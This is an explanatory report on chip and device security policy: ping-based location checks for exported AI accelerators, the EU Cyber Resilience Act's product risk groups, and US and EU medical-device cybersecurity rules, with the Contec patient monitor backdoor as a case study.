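A ping-based check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A secure version works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key from its root of trust and returns it.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the right chip. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
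4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test. The chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = delay in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 km

Suppose a company exports an accelerator to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and there is a landmark server in nearby Singapore. If the chip's reply reaches the server after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 4 ÷ 2 × 200 = 400 kilometres away. It can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, because Hainan's southern tip is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a round trip would take about 20 milliseconds.

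If the chip replies after 30 milliseconds, the circle grows to 3,000 kilometres and includes southern China. But the chip may still be in Johor, with a busy network or a long cable route delaying its reply. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply is very little help in locating it.

A smuggler can slow a chip's reply but cannot speed it up. Someone in China could place a relay in Singapore, for example, but the relay would have to forward the random number to the chip for signing, and the detour would add a measurable delay.

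Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature also adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius, which makes little difference in Johor but a lot near a Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out a Chinese location only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds, including the time for the signature. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in, which is reasonable for most of the world if there are enough landmarks.

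### CSET's comparison of location checks

CSET's 2026 study, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five kinds of location check. An inspector can visit the data centre, or the owner can post chips for examination or show them on video. Inventory software can list the chips in use. Geolocation can rely on satellites, the networks that a chip connects to or pings.

The researchers judged whether each method's results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that passes. The June text is more permissive because it also allows company statements, which were not among the five kinds of method in the study.

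The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform pings in any of them. With so many scenarios, the ranking probably doesn't depend on one assumption, although they all share the same underlying model. The ranking doesn't show how much smuggling either method would prevent. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says that how much they would deter it is unknowable.

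Feldgoise also says that pings have serious limitations. A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet so that it never responds. BIS would notice the missing response, but a broken chip or one in a military network with no outside connection would also fail to respond, so somebody would have to visit to find out why. CSET therefore recommends inspections as a supplement to pings, especially for following up on leads.

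A stolen key would be a worse problem for location checks than a chip that doesn't reply. An accomplice with a copy of the chip's key could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen, and every reply would arrive on time with a valid signature. TEE.fail reports copying such keys from server processors but not from a GPU, so it doesn't prove that this attack would work on an H100. But a smuggler has the chip in hand and can spend months trying to extract the key.

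Location pings also can't identify who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will pass every location check. The December defence bill would separately make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

### The dispute over whether the checks would work

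The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology and semiconductor trade associations argued in a letter that the technology needed years of further review and should first be validated at the scale of a global deployment.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that this demand is circular, because nobody can test the checks globally while the industry opposes deploying them. It says that working prototypes already run on H100s and that NVIDIA itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Chips already report their temperature and power use, so the group argues that adding location would be a small change.

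Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, says that NVIDIA went further in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, NVIDIA's representatives responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an obvious interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with the public statement that the CAIS Action Fund quotes.

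The two sides are partly discussing different questions. A company that can make a chip respond to a ping has shown that the checks are feasible, and the evidence for this is good. It is much less certain whether the checks would withstand smugglers who have the hardware and a strong financial motive, and testing prototypes with cooperative users can't settle that. The June text seems to address this problem by requiring the department, when it considers stronger mechanisms, to estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale.

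The same assessment must consider whether the mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities. Location checks add code that has to communicate with outside systems, and this code could have flaws, as NVIDIA's driver did in GPUBreach. A hospital or telephone company abroad would take on this extra risk even though the checks do not benefit its patients or callers. The risk may well be small, but regulators who want stricter security in critical sectors would have reason to examine the location-check code as closely as the chip.

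In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country they are in. Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. It seems unsuited to this, because a customer who diverts chips has no reason to run it honestly. CSET's finding that inventory tools are not secure enough supports this view.

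The government and NVIDIA both acted in November 2026, while Congress was still negotiating. The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Two weeks later, NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export control and national security programmes. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) notes that this came in the week Huang was due to testify before Congress. Voluntary programmes are a weak substitute for a legal duty because NVIDIA can change them at any time.

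Foster wants stricter rules than the Chip Security Act. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would bring back the risk of interrupting patient care, which the June text avoids.

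## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: how digital products are sorted by risk

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sorts chips and nearly every other connected product on sale in the EU by main function, whereas US export rules sort chips by speed, market and destination. Products in all four of the Act's groups must meet the same security requirements. The groups differ mainly in who checks compliance.

The act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software that can exchange data with another device or a network. A graphics card qualifies because it exchanges data with the computer it is installed in. A component counts as a product in its own right only if a company sells it separately. Medical devices and products made exclusively for defence are exempt.

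*Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act*, a journal article, identifies product safety law as one of the act's foundations. This explains why most of the duties fall on manufacturers, and why the CE marking, already used on toys and kettles, will also cover cybersecurity.

### The four groups and their hardware

A product belongs to the ordinary group if it fits none of the act's listed categories, which comprise 19 for important products in class I, four for important products in class II and three for critical products. Important products either protect the security of other products or could harm many other products or their users if an attacker took control. Critical products are those that essential services or supply chains depend on.

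In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted technical descriptions of all these categories in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025). The hardware below comes from its two annexes, *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) and *Annex II Critical Products with Digital Elements* (2025).

| Group | Hardware |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anything not listed below, generally including smartphones |
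| Important, class I | Processors, microcontrollers and custom chips with security functions; routers, modems, switches and network cards; fingerprint and other access readers; smart speakers, door locks, home cameras, baby monitors and alarms; connected toys; wearables for health monitoring or for children |
| Important, class II | Firewalls and intrusion detectors; tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers |
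| Critical | Payment terminals and hardware security modules, which create and guard keys inside a protective casing; smart meter gateways; smartcards and secure elements |

A secure element is a chip, or a section of one, that stores secrets such as payment credentials. It is designed to resist stronger attackers than the processors in class I and class II are. The Commission measures this resistance with AVA_VAN, the part of Common Criteria that grades it from 1 to 5. Tamper-resistant processors in class II have level 2 or 3, which corresponds to the attackers assumed at EAL2 to EAL4. Secure elements have at least level 4, which corresponds to the moderate attacker assumed at EAL5.

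A chip with stronger protection therefore gets a stricter check, which makes sense because buyers can't easily test the claim of tamper resistance they rely on. But the act doesn't require anyone to put a tamper-resistant chip in a roadside base station, however exposed the site is.

### Requirements that all products share

Every maker must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, taking into account its purpose, its foreseeable use and its surroundings. The assessment determines how each requirement applies, so a riskier product may need stronger protection even within the same group. A maker that considers a requirement irrelevant has to justify this in writing. The main requirements are:

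- no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale
- secure default settings
- protection against unauthorised access and against the theft or manipulation of data
- essential functions that stay available, even after an incident
- security updates, which install automatically by default where this is appropriate
- a list of the product's software components and a contact address for people who find vulnerabilities
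- free and prompt repair of vulnerabilities throughout the support period

The support period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The European Union gives processors and routers as examples of products that often need longer. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy the product. Automatic updates are not required for components or for equipment in professional networks, where an update at the wrong moment could interrupt operations.

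The Rowhammer attacks show how much depends on the maker's risk assessment. NVIDIA's RTX A6000 had error correction off by default, and it is unclear whether a maker could still sell a card that way once the act fully applies. The act requires secure defaults, which suggests it could not. But a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practice, and a maker might argue that a workstation card has a single user. It could also state that the card is intended only for trusted environments. These arguments would be weak for a card that cloud companies are known to rent out, because the maker must consider foreseeable as well as intended use.

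Even a strict reading of the act would not help the cloud customers who could not turn on error correction, because the act applies to companies that make, import or distribute products. Cloud companies instead fall under NIS 2, an EU directive on the security of organisations that provide important services.

### Who checks compliance

For an ordinary product, the maker can do the whole assessment itself:

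1. It compiles a technical file with the design, the risk assessment and the test results.
2. It makes sure that production and the handling of vulnerabilities match the file.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the product.
4. It adds the CE marking and keeps the file for at least ten years.

Nobody outside the company has to read the file unless a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, asks for it.

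An outside examination involves a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has assessed and reported to the Commission. The most common form of examination in EU product law looks at a product type:

1. The maker applies to one notified body and submits the technical file with supporting evidence.
2. The notified body examines the design and the maker's process for handling vulnerabilities, and tests specimens of one or more critical parts.
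3. If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The maker must report later changes that might affect compliance.
4. The maker declares that the units it produces match the approved type, and the notified body periodically audits how it handles vulnerabilities.

Testing specimens may not be enough for graphics memory, because cards of the same model differ so much in how easily their bits flip.

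A maker can instead have a notified body approve and monitor its quality system for designing, testing and maintaining products. This is probably more practical for a company with many similar models.

European certification is another option. The scheme most relevant to chips is the European Common Criteria scheme, or EUCC, which the Commission adopted in January 2024. This voluntary scheme covers products such as microprocessors and hardware security modules. The maker lists the security functions it claims, a laboratory evaluates the product against them, and a certification body decides whether to certify it. In December 2025, the Commission amended the scheme through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which covers, among other things, certifying product series and keeping assurance up to date.

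An EUCC certificate can show compliance only with the requirements it covers. The Commission can specify which certification schemes may be used to show compliance. A certificate from one of these schemes can replace the notified body's examination if its assurance level is at least "substantial".

| Group | May the maker check its own product? | Other procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Outside examination or certification, if the maker prefers |
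| Class I | Only where it fully applies recognised standards, specifications or a certification scheme | Outside examination for everything else |
| Class II | No | Outside examination or certification |
| Critical | No | As for class II, unless the Commission makes certification compulsory |

Critical products therefore face stricter rules than class II products only if the Commission uses its power to require certificates. Otherwise, a secure element (critical) and a firewall (class II) go through the same procedures. Before requiring certificates, the Commission would have to study the effect on the market and check whether EU countries were ready.

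### Where AI hardware falls

A product's group depends on its "core functionality", which the act does not define but the European Commission explains with examples. A smartphone contains an operating system and often a password manager, which are both class I products when sold separately. Neither is the phone's core function, so the phone is generally an ordinary product. A router with a built-in firewall stays in class I because its core function is still that of a router.

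The Commission published further guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a consultancy's summary, says this guidance also relies on core functionality and disregards ancillary features. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, although authorities and notified bodies are expected to consult it. A maker's instructions and advertising count as evidence because the act uses them to establish a product's intended purpose.

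The Act seems surprisingly lenient on phones, given how much private information they hold and how easily people lose them. A secure element that a phone maker buys from a supplier must have gone through the stricter procedure for critical products. If the phone maker designs its own secure element and never sells it separately, the element appears to avoid that procedure because it is not a product in its own right. The phone as a whole must still be secure, but its maker can assess this without an outside check.

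The European Commission does not mention GPUs or AI accelerators in its category descriptions. An H100 GPU might fit either of two categories in class I. One is for microprocessors that carry out "central processing functions" and have security functions that protect something beyond the chip itself. The H100 has secure boot, key storage and confidential computing, but the server's main processor normally does the central processing. The other category is for custom chips that have similar security functions and are designed for a specific task. A chip that can only run AI models fits this description well, but a GPU fits it less well because it can also run weather simulations or draw images.

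It is also debatable whether the accelerator's security functions protect anything beyond the chip. Secure boot mostly protects the H100, but confidential computing also protects the customer's data and model, which is a reason to buy the chip. There is therefore a fairly strong case for putting an accelerator in class I if its maker advertises it for confidential computing. An accelerator without this function is more likely to be an ordinary product.

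Both descriptions cover integrated circuits, so a company that sells accelerators on cards or in complete servers could argue that the chip is only a component. Accelerators that do the same work with similar protection could also end up in three different groups. Adding tamper resistance could move a GPU to class II if the GPU counts as a microprocessor. A custom AI chip would stay in class I, because class II has no category for tamper-resistant custom chips. A server in a casing that detects intrusion might even count as critical, since the European Commission includes devices that process sensitive data inside such a casing.

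The manufacturer first chooses the product's category, and a market surveillance authority can challenge that choice. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive answer, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act.

A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 is almost certainly an ordinary product, because its core function is to draw images and its maker doesn't sell it to protect other products. An accelerator without confidential computing is probably one too, even though US export law treats accelerators and gaming cards very differently.

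AI wearables can fall almost anywhere:

- A smartwatch that tracks its owner's heart rate for health purposes is in class I.
- Any connected wearable intended for children under 14 is also in class I.
- A device that a maker sells for diagnosing illness would normally fall under medical-device law instead.
- A pendant that listens to conversations and answers questions has no obvious category.

The pendant most closely matches the class I category for smart home assistants, which respond to spoken or written requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices in the home. A pendant that books taxis gives access to other services, but it is hardly a smart home product. If it counts as an ordinary product, it would get a lighter check than a step counter sold for health monitoring, even though it records everyone its owner meets.

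Some of these products may also count as high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. If they meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, they also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the declaration of conformity covers them. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies to these products, but a maker can't use self-assessment under the AI Act to avoid an outside examination that the Cyber Resilience Act requires.

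### The same check for a hospital and a household

A router is in class I and goes through the same check whether it is used in a hospital or a home. If the maker fully applied a recognised standard, it may have done the check itself. If the maker advertises the router for hospitals, its risk assessment should cover hospital use, but the advertising would not move the router to class II.

Uniform treatment is convenient for makers because one assessment is valid throughout the EU. National governments may not add cybersecurity requirements for selling a product that complies with the act.

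Governments can treat critical sectors more strictly through rules on buying and using products. They can set extra requirements for products bought or used for specific purposes, provided the requirements are necessary and proportionate. They can also require essential organisations under NIS 2 to use more secure products. Any buyer can write its own conditions into a contract, but a small clinic may lack the expertise to choose them and the purchasing power to insist on them.

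The buyer's sector can affect the act's own procedures in one case. If the Commission makes certification compulsory for a critical product, it must consider how heavily essential organisations depend on that product, and it may require the highest assurance level for products intended for them. A secure element for hospital equipment could then need a higher certificate than one for a loyalty card. This rule is the closest the act comes to a tier for critical sectors, and it would cover only a few kinds of hardware.

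### Reporting duties and the timetable

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on notified bodies apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Target date for having enough notified bodies |
| 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties apply |

The reporting duties took effect on schedule, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. A maker that learns of an attack using a vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and more details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September but does not record when the maker became aware of the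 vulnerability. Authorities will therefore need the maker's own records to tell whether it met the 24-hour deadline.

The reporting duty applies only when a malicious attacker has used the vulnerability. Discoveries by good-faith researchers are exempt, so the GPUHammer and GPUThor experiments alone would not have obliged NVIDIA to report anything. Customers would have had to rely on NVIDIA's public advice, as they did in 2025 and 2026.

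The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The other duties will apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027, so an accelerator that a hospital bought in 2026 can stay in use without meeting the new requirements. But every unit sold for the first time after that date must comply, even if the model is several years old.

### Delayed standards and the radio-equipment rules

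Harmonised standards turn the act's general requirements into technical specifications. A product that follows one is presumed to comply, but only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. As of 27 July 2026, the Commission had not cited any standard for the act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* reported in August that the standards organisation ETSI had released 17 draft standards for approval, with final versions expected by December 2026. They cover routers, firewalls, smart-home devices, toys and wearables, among other products. None of the examples in the article is a processor, so chipmakers may depend on other standards. The Commission has to assess each finished standard before citing it.

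A delay in the standards would affect class I most, because its makers can check their own products only if there are recognised standards or specifications to apply. Without these, makers of routers, smart locks and security processors would all need notified bodies at about the same time. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are late, but only as a last resort.

The EU had a similar problem with its earlier rules for consumer devices. In 2021, the Commission adopted security requirements for certain radio equipment, such as connected phones, toys and wearables. The requirements covered privacy, fraud and harm to networks. They were due to apply from August 2024, but the Commission postponed them by a year because the standards were not ready.

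The Cyber Resilience Act includes all the radio-equipment requirements and extends similar duties to products without a radio, such as graphics cards. Lawmakers expected the Commission to repeal or amend the older rules to avoid duplication. Organisations approved to assess radio equipment need a new assessment to work under the act, although authorities can reuse overlapping parts of the earlier one. Existing cybersecurity certificates under other EU product laws can generally remain valid until 11 June 2028, which should spread out some of the work.

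### Costs, small firms and open source

A small company may find even self-assessment expensive, because it has to document its risks, track its components and supply updates for years. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA found in the summer of 2026 that small firms were more aware of the act than able to comply with it. Lawmakers also recognised that translations and outside assessments could be costly.

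They responded with a simplified form for technical files, lower assessment fees for small and medium-sized firms, and training and test environments that national governments may offer. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The 2026 guidance contains 67 practical examples and focuses particularly on smaller companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. These measures reduce paperwork and legal uncertainty, but a small maker of smart cameras still has to meet the same security requirements as a large one. This is reasonable, since the maker's size doesn't matter to an attacker.

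AI hardware often runs on open-source software, and volunteers who publish such code for free have no income from it to pay for assessments. The act exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetise. Foundations that support projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no administrative fines. Makers of open-source products in class I or class II may assess their own products if they publish the technical file.

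The exemption shifts part of the work to companies that use the free code. A maker of an AI device must check the open-source components it builds in, fix any vulnerability it finds, and share the fix with the people who maintain the code. Volunteers may benefit from this. However, publishing a technical file is a weaker guarantee than an outside examination unless somebody competent reads the file.

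The shortage of assessors may be the hardest problem to solve by December 2027. National authorities could start approving notified bodies under the act only in June 2026, and member states must only "strive" to have enough of them by December 2026. If an assessment by a notified body took seventeen months, roughly the minimum for the H100's validation under FIPS 140-3, a maker would have had to apply by July 2026 to finish on time. Assessment under the act follows a different procedure and may well be faster, but in July 2026 makers still had no cited standard to design for.

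## Healthcare: security rules for medical devices

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices because the EU has separate laws for them. In both the EU and the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating illness, regardless of the chip inside it. A company that sells a computer for office work has no duties under medical-device law, but if it sells the same computer for finding tumours in scans, it usually has to satisfy a regulator or a notified body first.

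The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), treats security as part of patient safety. One of its examples is a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere.

### Section 524B in the United States

Congress added section 524B to the food and drug law in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* contains the full text. It applies to any "cyber device", which has to meet three conditions:

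- it contains software, or consists entirely of software, that the maker validated, installed or authorised
- it can connect to the internet
- it has technical features that could be vulnerable to attack

The FDA interprets the second condition broadly. A device with Bluetooth or a USB port meets it, even if only repair technicians use the port and the maker never meant the device to go online. Almost any medical device that runs AI is therefore likely to qualify, whatever its chip's speed.

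The maker must submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device is sold. FDA recommends that the plan list the people responsible, the sources they will monitor and the time they need to develop a patch.

By law, makers must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible", and other unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify. The law doesn't set a number of days for either. FDA says the cycle should depend partly on risk, so a surgical robot may need faster updates than a connected thermometer. But FDA also expects makers to consider whether an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other devices on the hospital's network.

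Makers must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital with these lists can check which of its devices use that component. FDA counts firmware as software, so a GPU's firmware and driver should appear on the list. The list need not include the chip itself, so a hospital may be unable to tell whether a scanner's graphics card has the type of memory that Rowhammer attacks can corrupt.

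Section 524B contains no explicit power to refuse an application, but FDA can do so at two stages. The first is a check that the application is complete. Section 524B became part of this "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October 2023 (Won and Shapiro, 2023, *It's the Law Now*). Before then, FDA generally did not turn away an application solely for failing to meet section 524B, according to JD Supra.

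FDA can also reject a complete application because the device is not secure enough. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the maker can't supply adequate test data, FDA would probably find that the software is not equivalent to the older product. Makers therefore can't rely on the security standards from when the older product went on sale.

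The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may comply with the law in other ways. It recommends hardware-based security for authentication "when possible", but it doesn't require manufacturers to buy a chip with a particular certificate. For commands that could harm a patient, it recommends an additional physical action, such as pressing a switch.

### Risk classes and the AI Act in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes by the harm they could do.

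| Class | Example | Software that informs diagnosis or treatment | Who checks the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchair | Normally in a higher class | The maker, with some exceptions |
| IIa | Hearing aid | The usual class | Notified body |
| IIb | Ventilator, X-ray scanner | If a wrong decision could seriously harm health or lead to surgery | Notified body, in more depth |
| III | Pacemaker | If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm | Notified body, in the most depth |

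A program that looks for strokes in brain scans would probably be in class IIb or III, because a missed stroke can kill or disable the patient.

The regulation's security requirements apply to every class of device. A higher class mainly means closer checks, as under the Cyber Resilience Act. Makers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. They must also specify the minimum hardware, network features and security measures that the software needs.

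The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. An AI function in healthcare is high-risk if it is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Most AI that reads scans meets both conditions, because it is in class IIa or above. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that an AI component can also be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. A scanner maker that describes its dose-setting program as a convenience feature might therefore still have to meet the duties.

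The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data or making small changes to an image so that the model misreads it. These requirements apply to the AI system as a whole and do not set a security grade for its chip.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems already on the market by August 2028 will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation does not define a substantial change.

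### The proposed reform of EU device law

The duties may never apply in their present form to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would amend both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act's list of product laws. It would move medical devices to a part of that list where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The EU could then introduce similar requirements through medical-device law, but makers would not face them automatically in August 2028.

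The European Parliament (2025) says the proposal is meant to reduce the regulatory burden on makers. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the classification of some devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. If an AI program that reads scans moved to class I, its maker could generally assess it without an outside reviewer.

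Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. National health ministers agreed on their position on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text, so the existing regulation still applies.

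The German association TÜV-Verband criticised the committee for reducing independent checks and exempting devices from the AI Act. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* made similar objections to the ministers' position and proposed lighter checks only for makers with a proven record of quality and safety. The association's members include testing companies that earn money from these checks, but its concern is still reasonable because neither hospitals nor patients can easily test an AI model's security.

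### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor, shows how much damage a weakness in ordinary medical hardware could do. It tracks heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. Contec, which is headquartered in China, sells it for use in hospitals, clinics and homes in the EU and the United States.

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the monitor had a backdoor. An outside researcher had alerted the agency to a vulnerability and unusual network traffic. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes two functions that the agency found in all three firmware versions it examined.

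One function could replace the monitor's software. It turned on the network connection, contacted a fixed internet address and checked for a particular file there. If the file was present, the function overwrote the monitor's programs with the contents of a remote folder, without checking a signature or recording what it had replaced. The address belonged to a university, and whoever controlled it could have taken over the monitor.

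The other function sent patient data to the same address after the monitor started up. CISA tested this with an invented patient on a simulated network, and the monitor began sending the data immediately. The agency saw the monitor try to contact the real address but did not observe any communication with the university.

CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* (2025) gave the vulnerabilities a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at the same time. Staff might then see false readings or no readings for a whole ward.

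Contec sent CISA two repaired versions in late 2024. The second left the network connection off at startup, but the backdoor code turned it back on.

#### Was it deliberate?

CISA considered the first function "very unlikely" to be a normal update mechanism, because it had no integrity check, version tracking or proper log. The agency also thought that using a numerical address gave the function's author some deniability, since a named server would have been formally linked to its owner.

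The security company Claroty bought a monitor and extracted its firmware. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, Claroty argues instead that the cause was most likely careless design. Contec's manuals printed the address and told hospitals to give it to their own monitoring server. Contec should have chosen an address reserved for private networks, but it used one that also exists on the public internet. The data would go to the hospital's server if the hospital followed the manual, but could otherwise leave the hospital.

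Claroty could start the update function only by pressing a button while the monitor was booting. It also found that no files were available from the public address at the time.

Claroty's explanation of the address is more convincing, because a manufacturer would be unlikely to publish a secret channel in a manual. It doesn't prove that Contec acted innocently, since a deliberate backdoor could be disguised as poor design, and the function remained after two attempted repairs. CISA later added another "hidden function" vulnerability, reported by Claroty, in which the update program bypassed the monitor's network settings.

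FDA's recommendation that devices authenticate updates would have addressed careless design, but it would not have stopped a hostile maker. FDA reviews mainly the maker's own documents and test results, so it might also miss a function that the maker deliberately left out of them.

#### What hospitals had to do

Hospitals had to respond in the same way whatever Contec had intended. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) gave this advice:

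| How the hospital used the monitor | FDA's advice |
|---|---|
| It relied on remote monitoring | Unplug the monitor and stop using it |
| Staff could watch the patient in person | Remove the network cable, turn off wireless functions and use only the local display |
| Staff could not turn off the wireless functions | Unplug the monitor and stop using it |

FDA also told staff to check that the displayed readings matched the patient's actual condition. It knew of no injuries or security incidents caused by the vulnerabilities.

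The affected monitors could be hard to identify because another company, Epsimed, sold the same product under its own name as the MN-120. Some monitors had Wi-Fi or cellular functions, although FDA had authorised only wired connections. The Florida Attorney General took action against both companies under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that they had misrepresented the monitor's quality and concealed its security flaws.

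FDA announced a patch in July 2025, about five months after its warning. The patch removed all of the monitor's networking functions. This protected patients' data, but nurses could no longer follow several patients from a central screen.

The weakness had been public since at least 2022, when Claroty showed at its own conference that it could fake a patient's vital signs and disable the monitor with ransomware.

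### One AI model on three kinds of hardware

Suppose a company develops an AI model that looks for tumours in chest scans. The model may run on a certified scanner, a hospital's general-purpose GPU server or a doctor's phone. Its medical purpose is the same in each case, but medical device law covers different amounts of the hardware.

| Hardware | What is the medical device? | Who is mainly responsible for securing the hardware? |
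|---|---|---|
| Certified scanner | The whole scanner, including its GPU | The scanner's maker |
| Hospital GPU server | The AI program | The hospital, following the program maker's instructions |
| Doctor's phone | The app, if its maker intends it for diagnosis | The doctor or hospital, with updates from the phone's maker |

The GPU in the scanner is part of the device, so the maker has to consider the card's weaknesses in the risk assessment and supply patches for the card's firmware and driver. The maker can also choose a card with error-correcting memory and prevent anyone else from running programs on it.

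The server is not a medical device, because its maker sold it for general computing. The program is still a device under both section 524B and the Medical Device Regulation. Section 524B also requires reasonable assurance that "related systems" are secure, and FDA includes connections to a hospital's network among these. FDA considers related systems only as far as necessary to judge whether the device remains secure when it interacts with them, and it does not certify the hospital's server.

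The program's maker can tell the hospital to turn on error correction and the IOMMU, but it relies on the hospital to do so. This is risky if researchers or other departments share the server, because sharing makes Rowhammer attacks possible. Medical-device law therefore has little control over the hardware most exposed to these attacks. Hospitals' separate duties as operators of essential services may partly make up for this.

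The app's maker can specify which phones and operating systems are suitable and make the app run only on those. The phone remains an ordinary product under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the app only displays results from the hospital's server, the phone does not run the AI model, but a thief may still be able to read patients' scans on it.

A doctor could photograph a scan and upload it to a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot's maker doesn't intend it for medical use, neither the phone nor the chatbot will normally count as a medical device. The hospital can forbid this, but device regulators have little control over it. Yet a wrong answer from the chatbot could harm the patient as much as one from a certified scanner.

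### Fast patches and approved devices

Medical devices need quick software changes to stay secure, but these can conflict with medical approval, which depends on knowing exactly which version the maker tested. A hurried patch could close a vulnerability but also delay an alarm or distort an image.

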